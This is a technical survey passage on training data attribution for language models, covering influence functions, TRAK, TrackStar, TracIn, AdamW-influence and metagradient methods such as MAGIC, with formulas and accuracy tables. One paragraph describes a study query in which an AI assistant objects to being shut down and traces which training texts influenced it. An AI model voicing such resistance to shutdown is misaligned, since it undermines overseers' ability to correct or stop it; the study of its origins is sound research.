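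"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" applies the method to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. It covers only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters, and ignores any influence that passes through attention. On the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both agreed with it better than a plain dot product of gradients. This comparison tests the approximation to the formula but doesn't test how well the PBRF itself describes training.

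Inverting the curvature then no longer took most of the compute, but the method still needs a gradient for every candidate sequence, which for a whole corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried a keyword filter that kept the 10,000 sequences most similar in wording to the query, but it excluded the cases in which a model generalises between texts with few words in common. They also compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory at once, which let them compute each training gradient once for all the queries. This let them search at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, which was still a fraction of the corpus.

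One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence came from a science-fiction novel in which a crew has to leave behind a ship's computer called Hal.

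*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) later used EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. It estimated the curvature from a sample of 100,000 documents and computed scores for 5 million, again because scoring the entire corpus was infeasible.

### Random projection: TRAK and LoGra

Gradients as large as the model are too big to store for every training sequence. TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, shrinks each gradient $g_i$ from $p$ numbers to $k$ by multiplying it by a random matrix, $\phi_i=P^\top g_i$. Random projection roughly preserves dot products, which are all that the attribution formula needs. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes out the resulting scores, and for one training example they come to

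$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^\top\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,q_i$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the projected query gradient and the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected training gradients. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the curvature matrix and has only $k\times k$ entries. The factor $q_i$ is one minus the probability that the model gives to the example's correct output, so an example that the model already predicts well receives little weight. For 300 million parameters and $k=1{,}024$, the random matrix would fill more than a terabyte, so TRAK's software generates it in blocks and discards each block after use.

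Projecting gradients to $k$ dimensions adds noise to their dot products. For two gradients scaled to length 1, the error has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.03 for $k=1{,}024$ and 0.004 for $k=65{,}536$. This is small for any one pair, but among hundreds of millions of unrelated sequences, the largest chance error will be nearly six standard deviations. Even with $k=65{,}536$, some unrelated sequences can therefore score as high as a related one whose true dot product is below about 0.02.

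*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) also finds that, under its assumptions, projecting from $d$ dimensions to $k$ can multiply the scores of influential examples by about $k/d$, but those of unrelated examples by only about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is a smaller reduction. Suppose $k/d$ is 1/10,000 and an influential example has 50 times the score of an unrelated one before projection. After projection, it has half the score of the unrelated one. A larger $k$ avoids this but requires more storage.

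LoGra, from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), reduces the computation and memory needed for projection in large models. A layer's gradient is a sum of products $s\,a^\top$, so the software can project $s$ and $a$ separately and multiply the short vectors without forming the full gradient. For the layer of 4,096 inputs and outputs above, reducing each side to 64 dimensions gives 4,096 numbers per sequence. The two projection matrices have about half a million entries between them, compared with 69 billion for a single matrix that projects the whole gradient to the same size. The paper's aim was to credit or pay the people whose data trained a model, and it reports accuracy competitive with methods that need more computation.

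### TrackStar: a search through all the pretraining data

Chang and colleagues combined several of these ideas in TrackStar, the method whose results on fact tracing appeared earlier beside those of BM25. Each sequence, whether query or training passage, becomes one vector:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z;\theta)}{\sqrt V}, \qquad \text{score}=\frac{G(z_i)}{\lVert G(z_i)\rVert}\cdot\frac{G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}$$

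Dividing by $\sqrt V$ is the optimizer correction, where $V$ is the running average of squared gradients kept by the optimizer (here Adafactor, a relative of Adam). The correction prevents a few parameters with consistently large gradients from dominating every score. Because it is applied to both vectors, it in effect divides by a rough estimate of each parameter's curvature. $P$ is a two-sided projection, like LoGra's, to 65,536 dimensions.

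$R$ is a curvature estimate in the projected space, like TRAK's, except that Chang and colleagues mixed in gradients from the test questions, which reduces the weight of whatever all the questions share. Without this, passages that merely resembled the question template kept appearing in the results. Chang and colleagues also scaled every vector to length 1, because long passages have large gradients and would otherwise rank highly for every question.

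They trained models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through the English part of C4, a public web corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. The queries were 5,415 factual sentences to complete, such as one asking for the country where Carleton College is located. Before searching C4, they tested variants of the method on the 8-billion-parameter model with a simpler collection of 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, each annotated with the facts it states. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the first sentence that states the fact, and the average change in the answer's probability after one further training step on a retrieved sentence. Gecko is a text-embedding model that searches by similarity of meaning.

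| Way of choosing sentences | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated as stating the fact | – | +0.52% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Plain dot product of gradients | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Scaled to length 1 | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Scaled, with optimizer correction | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Scaled, with $R$ from the training text | 0.290 | +0.85% |
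| Scaled, with both corrections | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar (both, with $R$ mixed) | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Scaling the gradients to length 1 made the largest difference. The optimizer correction helped on its own but added little once $R$ was applied, probably because both correct for the typical size of gradients. The scaled score measures a passage's influence relative to the size of its gradient. This is useful for finding relevant text, but it no longer estimates how much removing the passage would change the model's behaviour on the query.

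Small benchmarks can overstate how well an attribution method works at scale, as TRAK's results show. When Chang and colleagues gave their version of TRAK only 300 wrong sentences per question to choose from, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. Against 19.6 million sentences, it was 0.001. They attribute this mainly to the lack of scaling and to TRAK's use of the gradient of a quantity that is related to the loss but differs from it.

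For 51.5% of the facts, TrackStar's top ten passages from all of C4 included one that a separate language model judged to state the fact, compared with 84.5% for BM25. The judge was wrong about one time in eight on a sample that people checked, which is too few errors to explain the difference. In the earlier comparison, TrackStar's passages still had a larger effect on the model's answer than BM25's.

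So a passage can have a high score without stating the fact. TrackStar did well on facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, but even then only about 40% of its top passages stated the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of a name in the fact. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about an American professor also called Alemayehu. The model may have learned to associate the name with Ethiopia. In another case, the question was about a Dutchman's native language, and the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam.

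Some of the retrieved text seems to be noise. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was a podcast listing about films and comics. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages accumulate many small, loosely relevant contributions until they outrank better passages.

### Routes that avoid inverting the curvature

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse with a covariance. Suppose that instead of one set of parameters there is a probability distribution over them, proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i w_iL(z_i;\theta))$, so that parameters with a low training loss are the most probable. Differentiating the average of the query with respect to one example's weight gives

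$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial w_i}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\theta),\,L(z_i;\theta)\big)$$

If the query's loss and a training sequence's loss tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, giving the sequence more weight lowers the query's loss. This relationship reduces to the classical formula when the training loss is quadratic with a single minimum, because the covariance of the parameters is then the inverse curvature divided by $n$. The covariance between the two losses is still defined where the curvature has no inverse.

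The method draws parameters from near one checkpoint by taking noisy gradient steps, and records the losses at each draw. The paper reports that it is as accurate as the best classical methods and scales better with model size. The drawback is sampling noise. A correlation estimated from 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.03, which would hide the small influence of most single sequences.

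Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use the fact that swapping the query and the training example leaves the influence product $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L$ unchanged when $f$ is a loss. They train the finished model on its own output for ten steps, and separately train it away from that output for ten steps. A training sequence's score is the difference between its losses under the two models. This takes two forward passes per sequence and no gradients for the training sequences, but the whole corpus must be scored again for each new query. Each training step also divides the gradient by a diagonal approximation to the curvature, so the method doesn't avoid curvature entirely.

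On a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, one training step on the 20 sequences ranked highest by Berdoz and colleagues' method changed the probability of the output by 77% on average, compared with 68% for BM25's choices, 10% for TrackStar's and 9% for random ones. They ran TrackStar without its question-specific correction, so this isn't quite the method that did well on C4, but a result so close to random is still a poor sign for it. They also use absolute values in both the score and the test, so their ranking mixes text that made the output more likely with text that made it less likely. A researcher looking for the source of a behaviour would need to restore the sign.

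Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, work with groups of training examples. For each of $K$ overlapping subsets of the data, they learn a small correction to the frozen model's output scores that imitates extra training on that subset. Applying the corrections to a query gives $K$ measured effects $y$, and the scores $w$ of single examples have to add up to them:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert y-Mw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

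$M$ is a table recording which examples belong to which subset. The largest experiment had 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million examples, so many different sets of scores would fit. The last term selects a set in which nearly all scores are zero. In theory, if only 50 examples mattered, the number of measurements needed would be on the order of 617, so 1,000 would be about right.

It is doubtful that only so few examples matter. Dagli and colleagues report that influence was concentrated in a few examples in their datasets. However, the top 1% of sequences carried only 12% to 52% of the positive influence for the queries that Grosse and colleagues examined on a 22-billion-parameter model, and 1% of 11.4 million examples is 114,000. Dagli and colleagues describe their corrections as grounded in retraining, but the training objective uses no retrained models. It rewards better predictions on a subset's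 own examples, unchanged predictions elsewhere and additive effects. Dagli and colleagues still report higher linear datamodeling scores than the gradient methods on pretraining data, in less than a twelfth of the strongest rival's running time.

### From a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

All these formulas assume a single stage of training, but the models people use have usually been fine-tuned as well. Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant but computed the scores on pretrained models. Their results therefore help explain how a model became able to produce a response, but provide little evidence about why the assistant gave it.

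A multi-stage influence function follows the effect through both stages. Suppose that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}\rVert^2$ for moving away from the pretrained parameters. The same steps as in the derivation above show that a small shift in $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ moves the fine-tuned parameters by $\alpha(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ times that shift, where $H_{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. The influence of a pretraining sequence on the fine-tuned model is then

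$$-\nabla f(\theta_{\mathrm{ft}})^\top\ \alpha\,(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\ H_{\mathrm{pre}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\theta_{\mathrm{pre}})$$

The extra factor measures how much of pretraining survives fine-tuning. Only a tenth of the shift remains in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $9\alpha$, while all of it remains in a direction where that loss is flat. In practice, fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so the formula is a reasonable guide if fine-tuning left the parameters close to where they started, but much less reliable after a long second stage.

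*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) uses EK-FAC to make this kind of calculation practical, and applies it to a fact-retrieval task and a case study of an instruction-following model. The paper also tests the common shortcut of scoring only the MLP blocks. In a single-stage test, the shortcut lowered its measure of estimate quality from 0.612 to 0.523. The shortcut made comparing a query with one training example about a quarter faster, but barely changed the time needed to fit the curvature.

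### What one checkpoint leaves out

The single-stage methods need the text of the training data and one checkpoint. TrackStar also uses the optimizer's averages of squared gradients, but anyone without them can estimate similar averages from gradients on a sample of the data. Multi-stage influence needs the pretrained checkpoint as well as the fine-tuned one. None of the formulas depends on the order of the data, so shuffling the training sequences would change the scores only through random error in the estimates. The methods are therefore practical even when nobody recorded the original order.

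Scores from a single checkpoint describe how the finished model would respond to a sequence, which may differ from what the sequence did during training. Suppose the model learned a fact from a passage early in training. When the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's output score had a size of 0.9. By the end of training, the probability is 0.999 and the size is 0.001. The passage's gradient at that token is now 900 times smaller, so other tokens in the passage may determine its score. Chang and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with very common facts, for which fewer of TrackStar's top passages state the answer. Scaling each vector to length 1 makes up for the lost size, but the direction is still that of the final gradient, which may differ from the direction in which the passage moved the parameters.

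A single-checkpoint score also leaves out the learning rate. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, so a passage in an early batch may have moved the parameters ten times as far as an identical passage in one of the last batches. Later training may have erased some of that movement or built on it.

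## Scoring along the training run: from TracIn to exact metagradients

The order of the data alone can decide whether an example helped. For example, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and is trained on two examples, A with a target of 1 and B with a target of 3. The loss on each example is half the squared distance between $\theta$ and its target. With a learning rate of 0.5, each training step moves $\theta$ halfway to the current example's target. The query is the same loss with a target of 2.

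If A comes first, $\theta$ moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If B comes first, $\theta$ moves to 1.5 and then back to 1.25. Compared with training on B alone, which ends at 1.5, A lowers the query loss by 0.094 when it comes first, because $\theta$ ends closer to 2, and raises it by 0.156 when it comes second.

An influence function computed from the finished model estimates the effect of removing A as −0.094 in both orders, which wrongly marks A as harmful in the first. Trajectory attribution follows an example's effect through the later training steps, so it can score the two orders differently.

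### How a change at one step reaches the final model

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, compared the real training run with a counterfactual one. When the model sees each example once, the counterfactual run starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches, except that example $z$ is missing from the batch at step $s$. The other examples in that batch keep their weights.

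Write $\delta_t$ for the difference between the two runs' parameters at step $t$. It is zero until step $s$, where the counterfactual run lacks the push from $z$:

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\,\nabla L(z;\theta_s)$$

From then on, both runs take gradients on the same batches but at slightly different parameters. The two gradients of batch $B_k$ differ by about $H_k\delta_k$, where $H_k$ is the curvature matrix of that batch's loss at $\theta_k$. Each later step therefore multiplies the difference by one factor:

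$$\delta_{k+1} \approx \delta_k - \eta_k H_k\delta_k = (I-\eta_k H_k)\,\delta_k$$

Applying all the factors, and then the query gradient, gives the estimated effect of removing $z$:

$$\Delta_z \approx \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z;\theta_s)$$

Hara and colleagues call the difference in parameters "SGD-influence", and later papers use the same name for this estimate. If $f$ is a loss, a positive value again means the example helped.

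In the opening example, A's gradient at $\theta=0$ is −1, so removing A from the first step shifts $\theta$ by −0.5. B's loss has a curvature of 1, so the step on B multiplies this shift by $1-0.5\times1=0.5$. The result is −0.25, exactly the change from 1.75 to 1.5. When B comes first, A's gradient at $\theta=1.5$ is +0.5 and no step follows, so the shift is +0.25. Multiplying the two shifts by their query gradients of −0.25 and −0.75 gives estimates of +0.063 and −0.188, compared with true effects of +0.094 and −0.156. Both estimates have the right sign, and their error comes entirely from treating the query loss as a straight line.

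The formula depends on the training stream in three ways. The position of $z$ determines the learning rate, the parameters at which to take its gradient, and the number of factors that follow. Batch membership determines every $H_k$, because each one is the curvature on the sequences in its batch. The order of the later batches matters too, because swapping two matrices usually changes their product. If the documents were right but their order was wrong, the formula would describe a different run.

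The factors determine whether later training erases or magnifies an effect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 in some direction, each step multiplies the difference by 0.9, so almost nothing remains after 100 steps. With a curvature of −0.1, each step multiplies it by 1.01, so it is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. Hara and colleagues' bound on the error of their estimate likewise shrinks as more steps follow if the curvature is always positive. Otherwise, the bound can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even though that result assumes a lower learning rate for longer runs.

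Hara and colleagues avoid building any of these matrices by working backwards from the end of training. They start with the query gradient $u$, take its dot product with each gradient in the last batch, replace $u$ by $u-\eta Hu$, and move to the previous batch. One sweep scores every training example for one query. Computing $Hu$ takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient, but the sweep needs the parameters from every step. Storing these for the smallest Pythia model would take about 40 terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

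### TracIn: credit at the step itself

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a simpler score, TracIn, which leaves out the product over later steps. If each step uses a single example, the total fall in the query loss over training is exactly the sum of the falls at the individual steps. TracIn credits each fall to the example used at that step. For small steps, the fall is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients. When a step uses a batch, each member gets its share:

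$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_t)$$

TracIn takes the query gradient at step $t$, whereas SGD-influence takes it at the end of training. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that this changes the question being answered. Most methods estimate how the model would differ if it had been trained on different data, while TracIn keeps the data fixed and accounts for how the model changed during training.

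The two questions can have very different answers. When A comes first in the example, the query loss falls from 2 to 1.125 at A's step and to 0.031 at B's. The exact version of TracIn therefore attributes 0.875 of the total fall of 1.969 to A. Removing A would raise the final loss by only 0.094, because B alone would lower the loss from 2 to 0.125.

Pruthi and colleagues prefer their question to the leave-one-out question when the data contains copies, because leave-one-out scores can be low for every copy of a text that taught the model a fact. TracIn credits each copy with the progress the model made at the step that used it. This reasonably describes how the model learned, but it doesn't predict what would happen if someone deleted the data.

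Computing TracIn exactly also requires the parameters at every step, so Pruthi and colleagues use a version that needs only saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla f(\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})$$

This version assumes that training uses every example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints. Training a language model in a single pass over its data violates this assumption, because training uses each sequence at only one step. The sum then treats a sequence as if it might have been used at every checkpoint. The table compares the scores for A in the opening example. A positive score means A helped.

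| Score for A | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removing A | +0.094 | −0.156 |
| SGD-influence | +0.063 | −0.188 |
| TracIn at A's own step | +1.000 | −0.125 |
| TracIn from the final checkpoint | −0.094 | −0.094 |
| Influence function | −0.094 | −0.094 |

The last two rows agree only because of the numbers chosen for the example. Neither method accounts for when A was used. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that ignoring the order is "in a sense" an improvement, because another run would shuffle the data differently. That holds for questions about the average model, but not for single-model attribution.

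On a small network for handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order formula's estimates and the real change in loss at each step. The choice of checkpoint mattered more than the error in this approximation. One checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. Pruthi and colleagues also changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the training images by their influence on their own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while influence functions restricted to the last layer found fewer than half.

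Finding wrong labels is useful, but it is only indirect evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing training examples. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that it is often unclear how success on such tasks relates to predicting the effect of retraining.

### Two ways to approximate the later steps

Bae and colleagues keep the product but avoid storing every step. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature keep roughly the same distribution within each. Suppose that over $K$ steps the learning rate is $\eta$ and the curvature in some direction stays near $h$. The product of $K$ factors is then

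$$(1-\eta h)^K \approx e^{-K\eta h}$$

An example with gradient $g$ in that direction might appear anywhere in the segment. With $N$ training examples and random batches, averaging over the possible positions gives an expected shift from removing it of about

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-K\eta h}}{h}\;g$$

If training continues long enough in a direction with positive curvature, the exponential vanishes and the shift becomes $g/(Nh)$, which is the ordinary influence function. In a nearly flat direction, the multiplier on $g/N$ approaches $K\eta$ instead of growing without limit. For $K\eta=1$, curvatures of 10 and 0.001 give multipliers of about 0.1 and 1, while the undamped influence function would give 0.1 and 1,000. The length of training therefore sets the amount of damping, so the researcher doesn't have to choose an arbitrary value.

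For an example in an early segment, the method also multiplies by the exponential factor of each later segment. Pretraining and fine-tuning can be separate segments, so the method suits models trained in stages. In their experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and estimated the curvature with EK-FAC. They report that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. However, its averages discard the order within a segment, and the tests averaged over repeated training runs. SOURCE is therefore better suited to predicting the average outcome of a training recipe than to explaining a single run.

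Data value embedding, from Wang and colleagues, keeps the individual steps and approximates the curvature. It replaces each $H_t$ by the average of $gg^\top$ over the batch, where $g$ is one sequence's gradient. One backward sweep then gives every sequence a vector $e_z$:

$$e_z=\eta_t\,(I-W_t)\,g_{t,z},\qquad W_{t-1}=W_t+\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in B_t}e_z\,g_{t,z}^\top$$

The sweep starts at the last step with $W_{T-1}=0$, since no later step can alter a change made there. At every earlier step, $I-W_t$ equals the product of all the later factors. Each batch adds a factor to this product, so the method doesn't have to recompute the whole matrix product for each example.

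The vector $e_z$ doesn't depend on the query, so after the sweep, the score for any query is the dot product of $e_z$ with the query's final gradient, divided by the batch size. This is a large advantage over Hara and colleagues' procedure, which needs a new sweep for each query. But $W_t$ has as many entries as a full curvature matrix, so in practice the method has to compress the gradients by random projection, which adds noise.

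### What changes when the optimizer is AdamW

The formulas above describe plain SGD and leave out AdamW's running averages. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They divide the error of a trajectory score into three parts:

- The formula may describe a different training procedure from the real one, for example the wrong optimizer, batches or learning rates.
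- The calculation may approximate the effect of a change, for example by keeping only its first-order part.
- Rounding and small variations in the order of GPU operations may alter the result even when the formula is right.

The last part was small in their experiments. Within the first part, they single out the optimizer, because a record of the training run can supply the right batches and learning rates but can't correct a formula that assumes SGD when the model was trained with AdamW.

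AdamW's first step shows how wrong the SGD formula can be. At that step, the corrected averages equal the gradient and its square, so AdamW moves each parameter by the learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the gradient's size (ignoring weight decay and $\epsilon$). If a parameter's gradient comes equally from two sequences in the batch, removing one halves the gradient but leaves the step unchanged. The SGD formula predicts a step half as long.

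Deng and colleagues therefore follow a change through the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages. Write a dot over a quantity for its rate of change as the sequence's weight falls, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. After the step that used the sequence, the change develops as follows:

$$\dot g_t=H_t\dot\theta_t,\qquad \dot m_t=\beta_1\dot m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t,\qquad \dot v_t=\beta_2\dot v_{t-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot\dot g_t$$

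$$\dot\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\dot\theta_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{\dot{\hat m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}-\frac{\hat m_t\odot\dot{\hat v}_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

At the step that used the sequence, $\dot g_t$ is the negative of the sequence's contribution to the batch gradient. In the first-step example, the two terms in the large brackets cancel, which correctly gives no change. The running averages then carry the effect into later steps. With $\beta_1=0.9$, only a tenth of a sequence's gradient enters the average at its own step, and the rest of its direct effect reaches the parameters over the following steps, even where the loss is flat.

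Deng and colleagues call the resulting score AdamW-influence. Like data value embedding, it uses a single backward sweep and the $gg^\top$ approximation to the curvature, but it takes about three times the memory and computation because it tracks three quantities. Ordinary random projection doesn't work here, because AdamW rescales each parameter separately and projection mixes the parameters. Instead, Deng and colleagues compute scores from a random selection of parameters and average them over several selections.

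They then tested both formulas against retraining. For each of a chosen set of training sequences, they repeated the run with that sequence missing from a single step. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations between the measured and predicted effects. All the models in it trained with AdamW, and the first two are small classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), one fully connected and one convolutional.

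| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
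| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimizer helped in every row and roughly doubled the correlation for GPT-2. But for Llama, a language model with about a billion parameters, the correlation was still only 0.276 at the highest learning rate. In a separate data-selection experiment, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model at $4\times10^{-5}$, nearly seven times that rate.

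The runs were also very short. Llama trained for 64 steps, on 512 instructions from the Alpaca dataset in batches of 8. Its listed settings include 100 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises from zero, so the learning rate apparently never reached the values in the table. GPT-2 trained for at most 96 steps. For each language model, Deng and colleagues measured the effect of removing only 50 sequences. The table is strong evidence that the optimizer matters, but it gives little reason to trust these scores over a pretraining run of 143,000 steps.

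### Why the error grows with the learning rate and the remaining steps

At every step, the calculation approximates a curved response with a straight line. Suppose that removing a sequence has shifted one parameter by $\delta=0.1$, and that the curvature there is zero but the gradient changes by $\frac12\delta^2$. A first-order formula predicts that the shift will stay at 0.1. After 100 steps, it actually falls to about 0.067 with a learning rate of 0.1, and to about 0.095 with a learning rate of 0.01. A higher learning rate makes each error larger, and more remaining steps allow more errors to accumulate. In a real run, a higher rate also makes the initial shift larger, and doubling the shift quadruples the part that the formula leaves out.

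Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in both digit classifiers, with smaller errors at lower learning rates and for examples used near the end of training. With only a few steps left, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates. They also derived a measure of the expected error that needs no retraining. It adds up the size of the neglected terms along the original run, and its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

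They then used short horizons to choose training data. At each step, they scored candidate examples by their predicted effect on a validation loss $K$ steps later and trained on the best ones. On MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$, as expected if a higher learning rate makes the predictions fail sooner. In all four settings, looking a few steps ahead did at least as well as scoring the data over a complete run and then training again on the best examples. Part of that advantage may come from choosing data to suit the model's current state, so the comparison doesn't measure attribution error alone.

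### Differentiating through the whole run

Another approach is to treat the entire training run as one long calculation and differentiate it exactly. The calculation takes the weights $w$ of the training examples as input and returns the value of the query, $F$, so the metagradient $\partial F/\partial w$ gives the effect of a small change in each weight. For plain SGD with exact curvature, it contains the same information as SGD-influence. Automatic differentiation can also handle AdamW's running averages without a separate formula or an approximation of the curvature.

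Let $s_t$ be everything that the optimizer carries from one step to the next, which for AdamW means the parameters and both averages. One training step is a function $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$. The calculation starts from the query's gradient with respect to the final state, $\Delta_T$, and works backwards:

$$\Delta_t=\left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top}\Delta_{t+1},\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\Delta_{t+1}$$

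The first equation carries the query gradient back through one step, which for SGD means multiplying it by $I-\eta_tH_t$. The second equation adds up the direct effect of the weights at every step.

In the opening example with A first, the query gradient at the end of training is −0.25. Going back through B's step halves it to −0.125. In the first step, $\theta$ rises by 0.5 per unit increase in A's weight, so A's metagradient is $0.5\times(-0.125)=-0.0625$. The predicted effect of removing A has the opposite sign, +0.0625, which is the earlier SGD-influence estimate.

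This procedure needs the states in reverse order, but training produces them forwards. Ordinary automatic differentiation would store every intermediate result. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that this would take terabytes even for a digit classifier. Storing only the optimizer's state at each step takes much less space, but still too much for a large model. Their algorithm, REPLAY, keeps a few states and recomputes the rest as needed.

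For a run of 1,000 steps, REPLAY might save every hundredth state during a first pass. It then reruns the last hundred steps from the state at step 900, saving every tenth state. From the state at step 990, it reruns the final ten steps and saves every state. It works backwards through these ten steps, deletes their states and rebuilds the ten before them, continuing until it reaches the start of training. For a run of $T$ steps with $k$ segments at each level, storage grows in proportion to $k\log_k T$, and the algorithm runs training about $1+\log_k T$ times. Here $k$ is 10, so REPLAY holds about 30 states instead of 1,000 and runs training about four times.

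Replaying works only if it reproduces the original states. Training must therefore be deterministic, with the same batches, random choices and arithmetic each time. If even one batch differs, the algorithm may still finish, but it will have computed the gradient for a different run.

An exact derivative can also be useless for predicting the effect of removing data. Suppose the query depends on one example's weight as $F(w)=w+0.01\sin(1000w)$. Removing the example moves $w$ from 1 to 0 and changes $F$ by about −1, but the slope at $w=1$ is 6.6, so a linear estimate predicts a change of −6.6. The estimate is wrong because the sine term adds at most 0.01 to $F$ but up to 10 to its slope.

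Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures often behave this way, with metagradients that are unhelpful or even infinite. They therefore look for metasmooth procedures, in which a small change to the training setup changes the metagradient only slightly. To test a procedure, they train three times, with the original setup, a small perturbation and twice that perturbation. They then check whether each parameter moves in the same direction over both halves of the change, giving more weight to parameters that move further. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means smoother training.

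Three changes made an image classifier's training smoother with little loss of accuracy: using a wider network, moving a normalisation layer in front of the activation function and scaling down the network's outputs. Researchers can choose a smooth procedure when they train a new model, but they can't change the procedure that produced an existing one, which is a practical problem when they want to attribute that model's behaviour.

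### How accurate MAGIC is

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes its scores with REPLAY. In each test, they retrained the model with a random 1% of the training data removed and everything else fixed. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on instruction data using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. MAGIC scored 0.97 there, while the other methods did no better than chance.

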